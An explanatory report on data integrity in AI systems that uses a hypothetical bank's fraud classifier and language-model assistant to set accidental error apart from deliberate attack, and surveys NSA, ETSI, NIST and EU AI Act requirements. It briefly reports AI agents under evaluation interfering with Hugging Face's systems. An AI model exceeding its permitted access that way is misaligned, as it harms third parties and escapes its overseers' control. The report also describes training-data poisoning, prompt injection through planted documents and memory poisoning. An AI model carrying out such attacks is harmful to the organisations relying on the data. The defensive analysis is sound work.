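# Data integrity in AI systems: reliability against error and resistance to manipulation

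## What data integrity means, and how error differs from attack

Data integrity means that data are correct, complete and free from unauthorised changes. It applies to any ledger or medical record, and people worried about it long before computers. It matters even more in artificial intelligence because most modern AI systems get their behaviour from data. Engineers supply examples, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. If the examples are wrong, the rule will probably be wrong too.

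Examples can be corrupted by accident, through a typing slip, a faulty sensor or a file transfer that stops halfway. Someone can also corrupt them deliberately so that the system serves their interests. A safeguard that catches accidental errors often fails against a person who has studied it, so it helps to distinguish two properties of a system. *Internal reliability* is its ability to work as intended when nobody is trying to make it fail, and *resistance to attack* is its ability to do so when someone is.

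A hypothetical bank with two AI systems illustrates the difference between error and attack. The first is a fraud classifier that labels card payments as likely fraudulent or likely legitimate. The bank retrains it every week on 1,000,000 past transactions that staff have labelled. The second is an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers staff questions by looking up passages in the bank's internal documents.

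### What there is to protect

Information security usually has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies them to neural networks and similar systems. Confidentiality means that data are protected against unauthorised access. An attacker breaches it by uncovering the patient records used to train a medical model, for example. Availability means that people can use services and data as intended. Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free from tampering. A successful attack on integrity might make an AI system produce specific wrong outputs.

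Berghoff and colleagues give the example of an attack on availability that makes a spam filter block legitimate messages. The filter is still running, but its output is wrong. They concede in a footnote that the common attacks on "availability" are really large-scale violations of the integrity of outputs, and that AI researchers have widely adopted the looser usage anyway. Anyone comparing two documents on AI security should expect such terms to be used inconsistently.

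An AI system holds at least three kinds of data that someone could damage. *Training data* are the examples the system learns from, such as the bank's million labelled transactions. *Model weights* are the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that training adjusts and that then determine every output. *Inputs* are what the finished system receives while it runs, such as a new card payment, or a staff member's question together with the documents the assistant looks up to answer it.

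In conventional software, a wrong entry does limited damage. If a clerk mistypes a balance, the bank's program computes the wrong interest on that account, but the formula for interest does not change. A learning system has no formula separate from the data. Berghoff and colleagues describe how a developer picks an untrained model, a training set and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the model until it performs well enough. Nobody writes the decision rule, and usually nobody can read it afterwards. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance states that models "learn their decision logic from data", so an attacker who controls the data can control how the system decides.

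If several hundred fraudulent gift-card purchases enter the bank's training set labelled "legitimate", training shifts the weights to fit those records. Next week's classifier may well give lower fraud scores to gift-card purchases in general, including thousands that nobody mislabelled. The training procedure receives only the records, so the resulting model is the same whether an analyst mislabelled them by mistake or a fraudster's accomplice did it deliberately. NSA warns that inaccurate material also compromises any further models that developers build on the first one.

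Someone who alters a model's weights changes its logic directly, without going through training. A bad input normally corrupts only the decision being made, but language models are a partial exception. The bank's assistant reads instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats it as evidence that many AI systems do not robustly distinguish data from instructions. In such systems, the separation between program and data is weak even after training.

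### Four meanings of "integrity"

The definition at the start of this section combines two ideas that many writers use separately. "Integrity" also has two other common meanings in work on AI.

In its narrowest sense, data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and extends it to model weights, code, software libraries and configuration files. An intruder who edits labels in the bank's training set breaks integrity in this sense, but an analyst who has permission to label the data and gets a label wrong does not.

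Berghoff and colleagues add correctness and completeness. If a nightly export job silently drops every transaction from one branch, the remaining records are still true and unaltered, but the training set is incomplete and the classifier will learn little about that branch's customers. Incorrect data can be very common. Berghoff and colleagues cite work in which as much as 30% of a dataset is mislabeled without any ill intent.

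A third sense applies to the whole system. Qi and colleagues define *system integrity* as the quality of a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. If a planted sentence in an internal document leads the bank's assistant to give staff a false payment procedure, the assistant has lost system integrity, even though its weights and training data are unchanged. Kasneci and Kasneci use the word more broadly still, describing five layers of integrity, one of which is whether an institution keeps a meaningful capacity to audit its AI systems, override them and learn from incidents. That layer is useful to assess at the bank, but it is only distantly related to data.

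The fourth sense refers to an event, the *integrity violation*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as deliberate interference that forces a model to misperform and produce the predictions an adversary wants. An attacker can cause one through *data poisoning*, deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, or through *evasion*, shaping an input so that the finished model misjudges it. A fraudster who arranges a payment so that the classifier lets it through has committed an integrity violation, even though no stored record has changed and the payment really did have that amount and time of day. The taxonomy expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

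Some events at the bank pull the four senses apart:

| Event | Data unaltered without authority? | Data correct and complete? | System unimpaired? | NIST "integrity violation"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst labels a fraud "legitimate" by mistake | Yes | No | Not if the model learns the error | No |
| An engineer without permission corrects a wrong label | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fraudster shapes a payment so that the classifier passes it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
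| An analyst with permission mislabels frauds for a bribe | Yes, read literally | No | Not if the model learns the false labels | Yes, if the model then errs as the briber wants |

The practical danger is that two parties may understand a guarantee of "integrity" differently. A data supplier may mean only that the file will arrive unchanged, while the bank may think the supplier is promising that the labels are correct.

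NSA quotes the US intelligence community's two-part definition of data integrity in a footnote. In general, integrity is the degree to which data "can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and because the data conform to the business rules that relate them to other data. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to them since. A business rule at the bank might require every refund to match an earlier payment. For data in transit, integrity has a narrower definition, the degree to which data have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program or a device).

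In the clause on movement, "unexpectedly" covers both a network glitch and a theft. "Verifiably" requires evidence, so intact data that nobody can check do not qualify. The definition does not directly require data to be true, so a transaction can have a clean history and satisfy every business rule but still have the wrong label.

Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* also takes a broad view of integrity. It counts the undo button as an integrity feature because it prevents accidental data loss, and the reboot because it returns a computer to a known good state. It sorts failures mainly by whether they occur in input, processing or storage, with a separate heading, "contextual integrity", for information that flows where it should not. Input failures include both the faulty sensor data behind a fatal Boeing 737 MAX crash and prompt injection. Storage failures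 include both a bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations and the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers inserted malicious code into software that went to 18,000 customers. An investigator can therefore infer little about intent from where the data went wrong.

### Two ways to draw the line

Many people distinguish error from attack by whether the cause lies inside or outside the system. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent statements of AI principles and found that "safety" generally refers to a system's proper internal functioning and the avoidance of unintended harm, while "security" concerns external threats. It also notes that a "reliable" system both performs as intended and resists compromise by unauthorised parties. Reliability in the absence of an adversary therefore needs the adjective "internal".

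Qi and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish safety from security. The first is what the work is meant to protect. Safety protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The second is the *threat model*, a statement of who might interfere, what they can reach and what they want. Safety work has mostly assumed no adversary, while security work starts by assuming one. Qi and colleagues present this distinction as a description of how two research communities developed, and they insist that risk management must cover both sets of objectives whichever definitions people prefer.

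Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, build on that paper but distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their example is a message that noise may garble or an enemy may alter. A plain checksum is enough to detect errors caused by noise, but detecting an enemy's changes requires a code made with a secret key.

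The two schemes agree on most cases but differ on a successful fraud. When a fraudster gets a payment past the classifier and a customer loses money, Qi and colleagues would class the defeat of the classifier as a security failure and the customer's loss as a matter of safety. Lin and colleagues assign the risk to security because it comes from a malicious actor, even if the consequence is a safety failure. A hardware fault that corrupts the classifier's weights is hard to place for a different reason. It damages the system itself, which points to security if the criterion is what is being protected, but it involves no adversary, which points to safety. Lin and colleagues' test classes the fault as a safety problem because nobody intended it.

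The intent test looks tidier, but it depends on knowing what somebody meant to do. The criterion of what is being protected is useful in a way that intent is not, as Qi and colleagues show with the dispute over "jailbreaks", inputs that get a language model past its own restrictions. Critics say the resulting bomb-making advice is too naive to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the developer meant to guarantee the restriction, so an attacker who breaks it has exposed a security failure whether or not harm follows today. By the same reasoning, the bank might count it as a security failure if a stranger gained the power to edit labels, even if the stranger changed none of them.

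Neither vocabulary has become standard. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues observe that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security.

### Average case and worst case

The difference between error and attack matters most when estimating risk. With enough records of past accidental failures, an engineer can predict roughly how many will come, although rare surprises still occur. Adversaries, however, look for the failures that suit them. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may be one that an attacker who controls the route can exploit every time.

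Suppose the bank's classifier wrongly passes fraud when a payment has one peculiar combination of features, which occurs in one payment in a million. The bank scores 1,000,000 payments a week and loses $500 on each one it misses, so it should expect about one miss, or $500, a week. A random test sample of 100,000 payments would have about a 90% chance of containing no example, so the bank's testers would probably never see the fault. If a fraudster finds the combination and sends 1,000 payments that fit it, the bank loses $500,000, whereas the expected loss on 1,000 ordinary payments is 50 cents. The bank's estimate of how often the combination occurs in ordinary traffic was accurate, but it couldn't predict the loss because the fraudster used the combination deliberately.

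The mathematics shows what has changed. Write L(f, x) for the loss when model f handles input x. Work on reliability usually tries to make the average loss small:

choose f to minimise the average of L(f, x), with x drawn from ordinary use.

Statisticians call this risk minimisation. Against an adversary the aim becomes

choose f to minimise the largest value of L(f, x), with x ranging over everything the attacker can produce.

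This is a minimax problem because the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. How often x occurs affects the average but not the maximum. Poisoned training data poses the same kind of problem, except that the attacker chooses among possible changes to the training set.

The second formula is useful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can produce. An attacker with unlimited power to rewrite the weights can always succeed, so a worst case without limits gives the bank no guidance. Threat models such as "a customer who can choose the details of his own payments" and "a contractor who can relabel 500 records a week" each define a worst case that the bank can study and perhaps bound.

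Protections against error and attack are also judged differently. The bank should keep a filter that removes 95% of accidental labelling errors. In security research, a single attack that is designed with knowledge of a defence and gets past it is often enough to discredit that defence. That verdict can be too harsh when applied to accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence against deliberately manipulated images still gave substantial protection against ordinary image corruption, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

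### Cases that strain the division

Intent is often unknown when a failure appears. Suppose the bank finds that 400 fraud labels have flipped to "legitimate" overnight, three days before the next retraining. The cause could be a bug in a script, a careless contractor or a bribed one. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the bank cannot yet say whether it has a safety problem or a security problem, and monitoring data seldom resolve this quickly. NSA likewise says that data an organisation buys or collects from others may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent".

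Even when we know everything about the people involved, it can be unclear whether to call what happened error or attack. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and give as an example Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to Schneier on Security, a "repeat after me" command made Tay echo whatever offensive content people fed it. Some of those people were probably playing. This hardly mattered to the designer, because they were searching for inputs that would make the system misbehave, and such a search finds rare faults whatever the motive.

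Anyone who equates attack with external threat will have trouble classifying insiders. The bribed analyst in the table above works at the bank, has a valid account and is permitted to write labels. Lin and colleagues list malicious insiders among the adversaries. The NSA tells organisations to secure data against insider threats from the moment they take it in, and Berghoff and colleagues want developers to examine the reliability of employees who label data by hand. The definition covers the analyst if "authority" means permission to do a task honestly, which he exceeded, rather than just write access, which he had. This is harder to apply in practice, because a computer can check write access but not honesty.

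AI systems can now be attackers too, and the same event can be an error for one organization and an attack on another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating interfered with the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was an internal failure for OpenAI, whose agents did something it had not intended, and an outside attack on Hugging Face.

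It also makes the test of intent harder to apply. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all people or organisations of people: hackers, criminal groups, agents of states and insiders. Philosophers disagree about whether software can intend anything, and the vocabulary is unsettled. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour by agents, and keeps the word in quotation marks. A defender doesn't need to settle the question, because worst-case reasoning is necessary when something selects its actions by whether they get past the defence. Unlike a failing disk, fraudsters do this, and an AI agent can too.

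### Keeping the two concerns apart, and managing them together

The best argument for separating the two concerns is that one tends to be neglected when they share a name. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a language model, by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI. A word count is weak evidence by itself, but their example from medicine is stronger. American makers of medical devices already worked under a framework for managing safety risks, yet in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. A team preoccupied with determined adversaries may also neglect error, rejecting a cheap measure that would have prevented many ordinary errors because an expert could bypass it.

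Secrecy is another reason to distinguish error from attack. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, because security details could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. Similarly, the bank can tell a supplier how often it finds wrong labels, but it would be unwise to reveal exactly which patterns of relabelling set off an alarm.

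However, each kind of failure can cause the other. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. They also describe the reverse, in which an attacker exploits a flaw that nobody planted, such as poor input checking or a predictable bias. A repair may then introduce a new weakness. If the bank's data-quality team learns that the classifier is unreliable on gift cards and files this as a low-priority accuracy problem, the security team may not find out until a fraudster exploits it.

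Defences against error and defences against attack can also interfere with each other. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately manipulated inputs, improves its worst-case performance but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Qi and colleagues note. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar conflict in systems like the bank's assistant, where letting the model look up documents may make its answers more accurate but also exposes it to hostile text. If one team works on accuracy and another on protection without talking to each other, each will improve its own results while worsening the other's, and nobody will have decided how much accuracy to give up for how much protection.

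The arguments for treating error and attack separately are strongest for threat models and tests. The bank needs separate figures for how often its classifier errs on ordinary payments and for what an attacker with stated powers can achieve, because it can infer little about one from a good result on the other. Joint management is easiest to justify for decisions that affect both figures and for the first response to a failure. A single team should handle the 400 flipped labels and be able to freeze Friday's retraining before anyone knows whether a script error or bribery was the cause.

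## Deciding what to protect and what the rules require

A team that finds 400 flipped labels can stop a retraining in time only if it knows which files feed the classifier, who can write to them and whom to call. A data inventory records this information. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from one of Europe's three official standards organisations, requires an inventory from anyone who develops an AI system, runs it or looks after its data. The inventory must also record how the items depend on each other.

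### Listing the data

Starting from an output and working backwards, asking at each step what could have changed it, is a safer way to list the data that need protection than going through the bank's servers one at a time. A search of the servers would find most of the files, but it could miss data that sit in a script or arrive from outside. If the classifier blocks a payment, for example, the list includes the payment's own details, the score above which the bank blocks payments, the classifier's weights, the million labelled transactions used to train it, and the customer complaints that led analysts to choose some of the labels. The list also includes the *test set*, the labelled transactions that the bank holds back to measure accuracy. The test set had no effect on the payment's score, but the bank relied on it when deciding to release that version of the classifier.

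The assistant's answers depend on the question, the documents it looks up, and the weights of the underlying language model, which the bank buys from a supplier. They also depend on the *system prompt*, instructions that the bank's developers place ahead of every conversation, and on the assistant's memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that it can reuse.

Some data never exist as a file. NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking the changes that a training program makes to data in the computer's working memory. If the bank's training script discards payments under $1 and counts every fraud ten times because fraud is rare, the classifier learns from a dataset that was never saved to disk. A small mistake in that script could do as much harm as thousands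 of wrong labels.

The bank's inventory might look like this:

| Item | A likely accident | A plausible attack | Who can write to it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transactions | The nightly export drops a branch | An intruder deletes records of past fraud | Payment systems, the export job, database administrators | Head of payments data |
| Fraud labels | An analyst picks the wrong label | A bribed analyst marks frauds "legitimate" | 40 analysts, a labelling contractor, relabelling scripts | Fraud operations manager |
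| Customer feedback | A customer disputes a payment he forgot making | Fraudsters confirm stolen-card payments as genuine | Any customer | Fraud operations manager |
| Test set | Training records slip in and inflate the score | An insider removes the cases that the classifier gets wrong | Data scientists | Head of model validation |
| Training script and blocking threshold | An edit discards valid payments | An insider raises the threshold for one type of payment | Data scientists, release engineers | Head of data science |
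| Classifier weights | The release job loads last month's file | An intruder substitutes altered weights | The training and release jobs, six administrators | Machine-learning platform manager |
| Assistant's weights | A supplier's update worsens routine answers | Someone tampers with the model before delivery | The supplier, platform administrators | Assistant's product manager |
| System prompt | An edit deletes a rule | An insider adds a misleading instruction | Assistant developers | Assistant's product manager |
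| Internal documents | An obsolete procedure stays in the folder | Someone plants text that the assistant treats as an instruction | Most staff, some contractors | The owner of each collection |
| Assistant's memory | The assistant saves a wrong fact and reuses it | A user plants a false fact that affects later answers | The assistant, from what users tell it | Assistant's product manager |
| Live payments and questions | A shop's terminal sends the wrong country code | A fraudster shapes a payment to get past the classifier | Anyone with a card, merchants, staff | Head of payments data; assistant's product manager |

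The column for write access may surprise the bank, which probably concentrates its security on the databases. Any customer can influence the labels by disputing a payment, and most employees can change what the assistant reads. NSA advises organisations to hold new data and user feedback to the same security standards as training data, and to repeat verification and validation each time they feed either into the model, which for the classifier means every week.

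ETSI uses the term *data custodian* for a person or organisation that controls the permissions and integrity of data, and recognises that one system may have several. The custodian of the test set should be someone outside the team that builds the classifier, because a high score makes that team look good.

Dependencies between rows also need recording. Suppose a faulty script marks every refunded fraud "legitimate" before the bank splits off its test set. The classifier learns the error, and the test scores it as correct. NSA recommends keeping training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap, which is sound advice, but using separate records won't expose the error if the same script labelled all of them.

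### Ranking accidents and attacks

The bank can't give every row the same protection. For accidents, it can estimate

expected yearly loss = accidents per year × average cost of one accident.

Suppose its records show that the export drops a branch four times a year, costing $30,000 each time in missed fraud and repairs, or $120,000 a year. The release job loads an old weights file once every two years at a cost of $100,000, or $50,000 a year. Protecting the export should come first, even though a single bad release costs more.

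These estimates are much less reliable for rare accidents. An engineer might guess that somebody will accidentally erase the blocking threshold once in 20 years, at a cost of $2 million. This also works out to $100,000 a year, but no record supports the 20-year figure. The bank might reasonably spend more to guard against this accident than its rank suggests, since one loss of $2 million could hurt it more than many small losses with the same total.

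For attacks, the formula can be badly misleading. The bank has never caught an analyst taking a bribe to mislabel frauds, so the recorded frequency is zero. Perhaps nobody has tried, or the bank failed to notice, or fraudsters have had easier options. The true rate could also jump within a week if somebody publishes a new attack method. Past frequency is still useful for some attacks. Criminals try stolen cards so often that the bank can forecast next month's attempts fairly well. Rare, targeted attacks on data need a different method.

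That method is to estimate what the attacker would have to consider. *Access* means who can already reach the data, and what it would take for anyone else to do so. *Effort* includes money, skill, time and the risk of getting caught. *Gain* is what the attacker gets out of it, which can be far less than the bank loses. With invented figures:

| Attack | Who has access | Effort | Attacker's gain | Bank's loss |
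|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters confirm stolen-card payments as genuine | Any customer | $10,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| An analyst mislabels frauds for a bribe | 40 analysts | $50,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| An intruder substitutes the classifier's weights | Six administrators, or whoever breaks into their accounts | $300,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |

Bribery earns the attacker a profit of $350,000, compared with $100,000 for substituting the weights and $50,000 for false confirmations. A criminal group with all three options would probably choose bribery, so the bank should deal with it first. But it shouldn't ignore the others, because far more people could try false confirmations, and altered weights would cost the bank the most.

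Suppose the bank requires a second analyst to approve every change from "fraud" to "legitimate". The group now has to bribe two people, which costs $100,000. If half of such schemes fail because somebody reports them, the expected gain falls to $200,000. Bribery is then no more profitable than substituting the weights, so the group may switch. The bank has to rank attacks again after each new control. It seldom has to do this for accidents, because fixing the export job, for example, doesn't make the release job more likely to fail.

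All of these numbers are guesses, but published research can improve some of them. NSA cites investigations from 2023 into large public datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one image collection, COYO-700M. NSA also reports an estimate that malicious editors could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by exploiting the known timing of its snapshots. These figures matter for the assistant's weights because language models usually learn from web data. They show that poisoning can take very little effort, but not that it would be worthwhile against this particular bank, since the attacker would have to guess which data the supplier will use and what the bank's staff will ask.

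An attacker's gain isn't always financial. A dismissed engineer may want revenge, so the bank should not score an attack at zero just because nobody could make money from it.

Official texts offer little help with this step. Megas and colleagues tell organisations to record the likelihood and impact of threats, and point them to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. But their list of new "attack vectors" includes both data poisoning and two problems that need no attacker: feedback loops that amplify errors, and gradual changes in the patterns a model has learned. They propose only standard cybersecurity practice for turning likelihoods into priorities for securing AI. The bank can use a catalogue to learn what others have tried, but it still has to work out who has access to its own data and what they could gain.

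The two rankings should stay separate. The accident figures are in dollars per year and the attack figures are in dollars per successful attempt, so adding them makes no sense. An item near the top of either ranking needs protection, and the fraud labels are probably near the top of both.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for error and attack. Its detailed rules on data apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's classifier is probably not high-risk. The assistant probably isn't either, unless the bank uses it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as evaluating employees. Banking and data-protection law apply regardless. If the bank also used its transaction records to train a credit-scoring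 model, that model would be high-risk, and three provisions would matter most for its data.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Providers must also manage the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and any remaining gaps or biases. These duties apply whether or not anyone corrupted the data on purpose.

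Article 15(4) requires a system in operation to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The Act suggests measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs shape future inputs. This can easily happen with a credit model. The bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses never produces the record that would correct the model.

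Article 15(5) requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address attacks on the training data or on components that somebody else trained, and inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

Article 10 applies if an export job leaves one branch out of the credit model's training data. Article 15(4) applies if an income figure arrives in the wrong currency while the model is running. If an outsider edits repayment records, Article 15(5) applies, and so does Article 10 because the edited records are wrong. It is less clear whether Article 15(5) covers an analyst who is bribed to enter false labels. The labels are errors under Article 10, but the analyst is an employee rather than a third party and has permission to write labels. The sentence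 in Article 15(5) about manipulated training data does not repeat the words "third parties", so a cautious provider would treat insiders as covered.

None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold, so providers have to judge how many wrong labels are compatible with "the best extent possible" and how capable an attacker they need to withstand. Article 15(5) requires security appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider will find it much easier to argue that its security is appropriate if it has ranked the plausible attacks and kept its reasoning.

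The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The credit model would fall under the December 2027 date.

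Technical standards should eventually supply much of the missing detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC, the other two official standards organisations. At the end of 2025 they were still drafting the standards on dataset quality and AI cybersecurity and hoped to have them ready in late 2026. Their slow progress was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. Before relying on any of these standards, a provider should check that its reference has been published, because the presumption doesn't apply until then.

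ETSI first published its requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, and in December it issued a new version as a European Standard. National standards organisations approved the standard by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026). But the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. The bank can follow the standard as good practice, but doing so would not by itself entitle the bank to presume that its credit model complies with Article 15.

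### Data security as a single heading

The guidance that NSA and its partners published in May 2025 is advice with no legal force of its own. It covers both error and attack under "data security" and examines three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and *data drift*, which is change over time in the data a system receives compared with its training data. The guidance maps these risks to the six stages of NIST's AI lifecycle. The right-hand column below adds the bank's own data.

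| Stage | What NSA focuses on | Risks covered | The bank's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Threat modelling, security and privacy from the start | Supply chain | The inventory itself |
| Collect and process data | Integrity, authenticity, access controls, secure transfer | Supply chain, malicious modification | Transactions, labels, feedback |
| Build and use the model | Protection from tampering, data quality, secure training | Supply chain, malicious modification | Training script, weights |
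| Verify and validate | Security and adversarial testing, checks on data integrity | Supply chain, malicious modification | Test set |
| Deploy and use | Access controls, secure connections, watching for anomalies | All three | System prompt, documents, live inputs |
| Operate and monitor | Repeated risk assessment, incident planning, audits | All three | Memory, logs, feedback for the next retraining |

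Supply-chain risk is present at every stage because a dataset or model from outside keeps affecting the system long after the bank has acquired it. Drift appears only in the last two stages because it can't show until the system is receiving new data. For the classifier, the bank repeats the stages from collection onwards every week.

The text is less orderly than the table. NSA's chapter on maliciously modified data also covers missing documentation, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates, none of which needs an attacker. This grouping has a practical advantage, since whoever checks incoming data will come across all of these problems together. But NSA often recommends a measure without saying whether it would work against someone who has studied it. For example, removing duplicates repairs the damage when an export job runs twice, but it doesn't remove a fraudster's false records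 if they are all different.

The guidance also lists ten general practices, from tracking provenance and encrypting data to deleting them securely. Most concern unauthorised change or disclosure. Only the advice to choose reliable and accurate sources deals directly with whether the data were right to begin with.

NSA leaves much to judgement. It calls the filtering of web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor" and says prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. How often to check for drift depends on the application, with continuous monitoring for fields such as healthcare. NSA also suggests that buyers of data or models consider demanding a formal certificate that these are free from *known* compromised data. The bank should read such a certificate carefully, because a supplier that never looked for compromised data could truthfully sign it. The bank would learn more from the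 supplier's filtering methods and test results, which NSA thinks providers should ideally disclose.

### ETSI's requirements and NIST's drafts

ETSI's April specification is closer to a checklist. It has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and distinguishes what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do. Most principles name the roles they apply to. The bank is both *developer* and *system operator* of its classifier because it builds and runs it. It has both roles for the assistant too, since it built a system around the supplier's model. ETSI notes that developers can be providers under the AI Act, and that operators can become providers if they change a system.

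One mandatory provision covers both error and attack by requiring developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. They must also check and clean data, and repeat this whenever they revise the model in response to feedback. Developers must keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and document how they obtained any public training data. ETSI requires this documentation because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A developer that has recorded each web address and download time, as ETSI recommends, can work out whether a reported attack affected its own copy of the data.

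A log of changes to the system prompt is recommended but not required. This seems too weak for the bank, where one edit can affect every answer the assistant gives.

ETSI lets operators choose controls based on cost and their tolerance for risk, and warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk with those controls in place. Under its specification, developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, but it is unclear whether the bank's weekly retraining counts as a major update. If it does, the bank faces 52 security assessments a year, and if it doesn't, a poisoned batch could reach live payments without being assessed. A reasonable compromise would be to run automated tests every week and a full assessment whenever the data sources or the training script change. The specification sets no minimum accuracy for labels or models.

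NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. The draft by Megas and colleagues applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and proposes a priority for each desired outcome, from 1 (most urgent) to 3. For securing AI systems, they give priority 1 to data inventories, to managing data throughout their life, and to protecting data while stored or in use. Backups get a 2. Protecting data in transit gets a 3, with no special measures for AI beyond standard practice. Megas and colleagues also want organisations to maintain data quality throughout a system's life so that mistakes don't spread, and they warn that it may be impossible to predict the effect of a small change without making it and testing the result.

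The other project will produce *control overlays*, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST (2026) outlined the overlay for predictive AI, which includes the bank's classifier. NIST suggests giving every training pipeline and service its own identity, with access only to the datasets it needs. If the bank's scoring service shared an account with its training job, someone who broke into the scoring service could also rewrite the labels. NIST also expects organisations to hold back any model that fails their quality metrics. Each organisation chooses its own metrics and pass mark, and the metrics can include how reliable the training data are.

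NIST selects the controls by starting from the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which leaves out failures without an adversary, so the overlay is likely to be stronger on attack than on error. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for "moderate"-impact systems in place, and NIST asked reviewers to comment on this assumption. A bank would have to decide whether "moderate" is right for a system that can block its customers' payments.

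NIST planned to publish a draft of this overlay by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists nothing newer than the January outline. NIST also intended to follow the other draft with an initial public draft in 2026, and held working sessions on it in April and May, but the *Cyber SI Profile* page still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new names come from an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their titles, so searches for updates should include both terms.

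### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor needs separate evidence about error and attack. A signed log of every label change can reveal who made each one, but not whether the labels are right. Some of what the auditor could request from the bank:

| Item | Evidence about error | Evidence about attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Written labelling rules; the error rate in a random sample that a second analyst checked | Everyone who can change labels; a log of changes by name; results of an authorised attempt to get false labels past the checks |
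| Training data | Counts by branch and date; known gaps; the origin of each source | Suppliers' certificates and test results; proof that the training job used the approved file |
| Test set | How the bank chose the cases; a check for overlap with the training data | Who can edit the set; who approved the last change |
| Weights | Accuracy of the released version, including on rare types of payment | Who released it; proof that the running version is the approved one |
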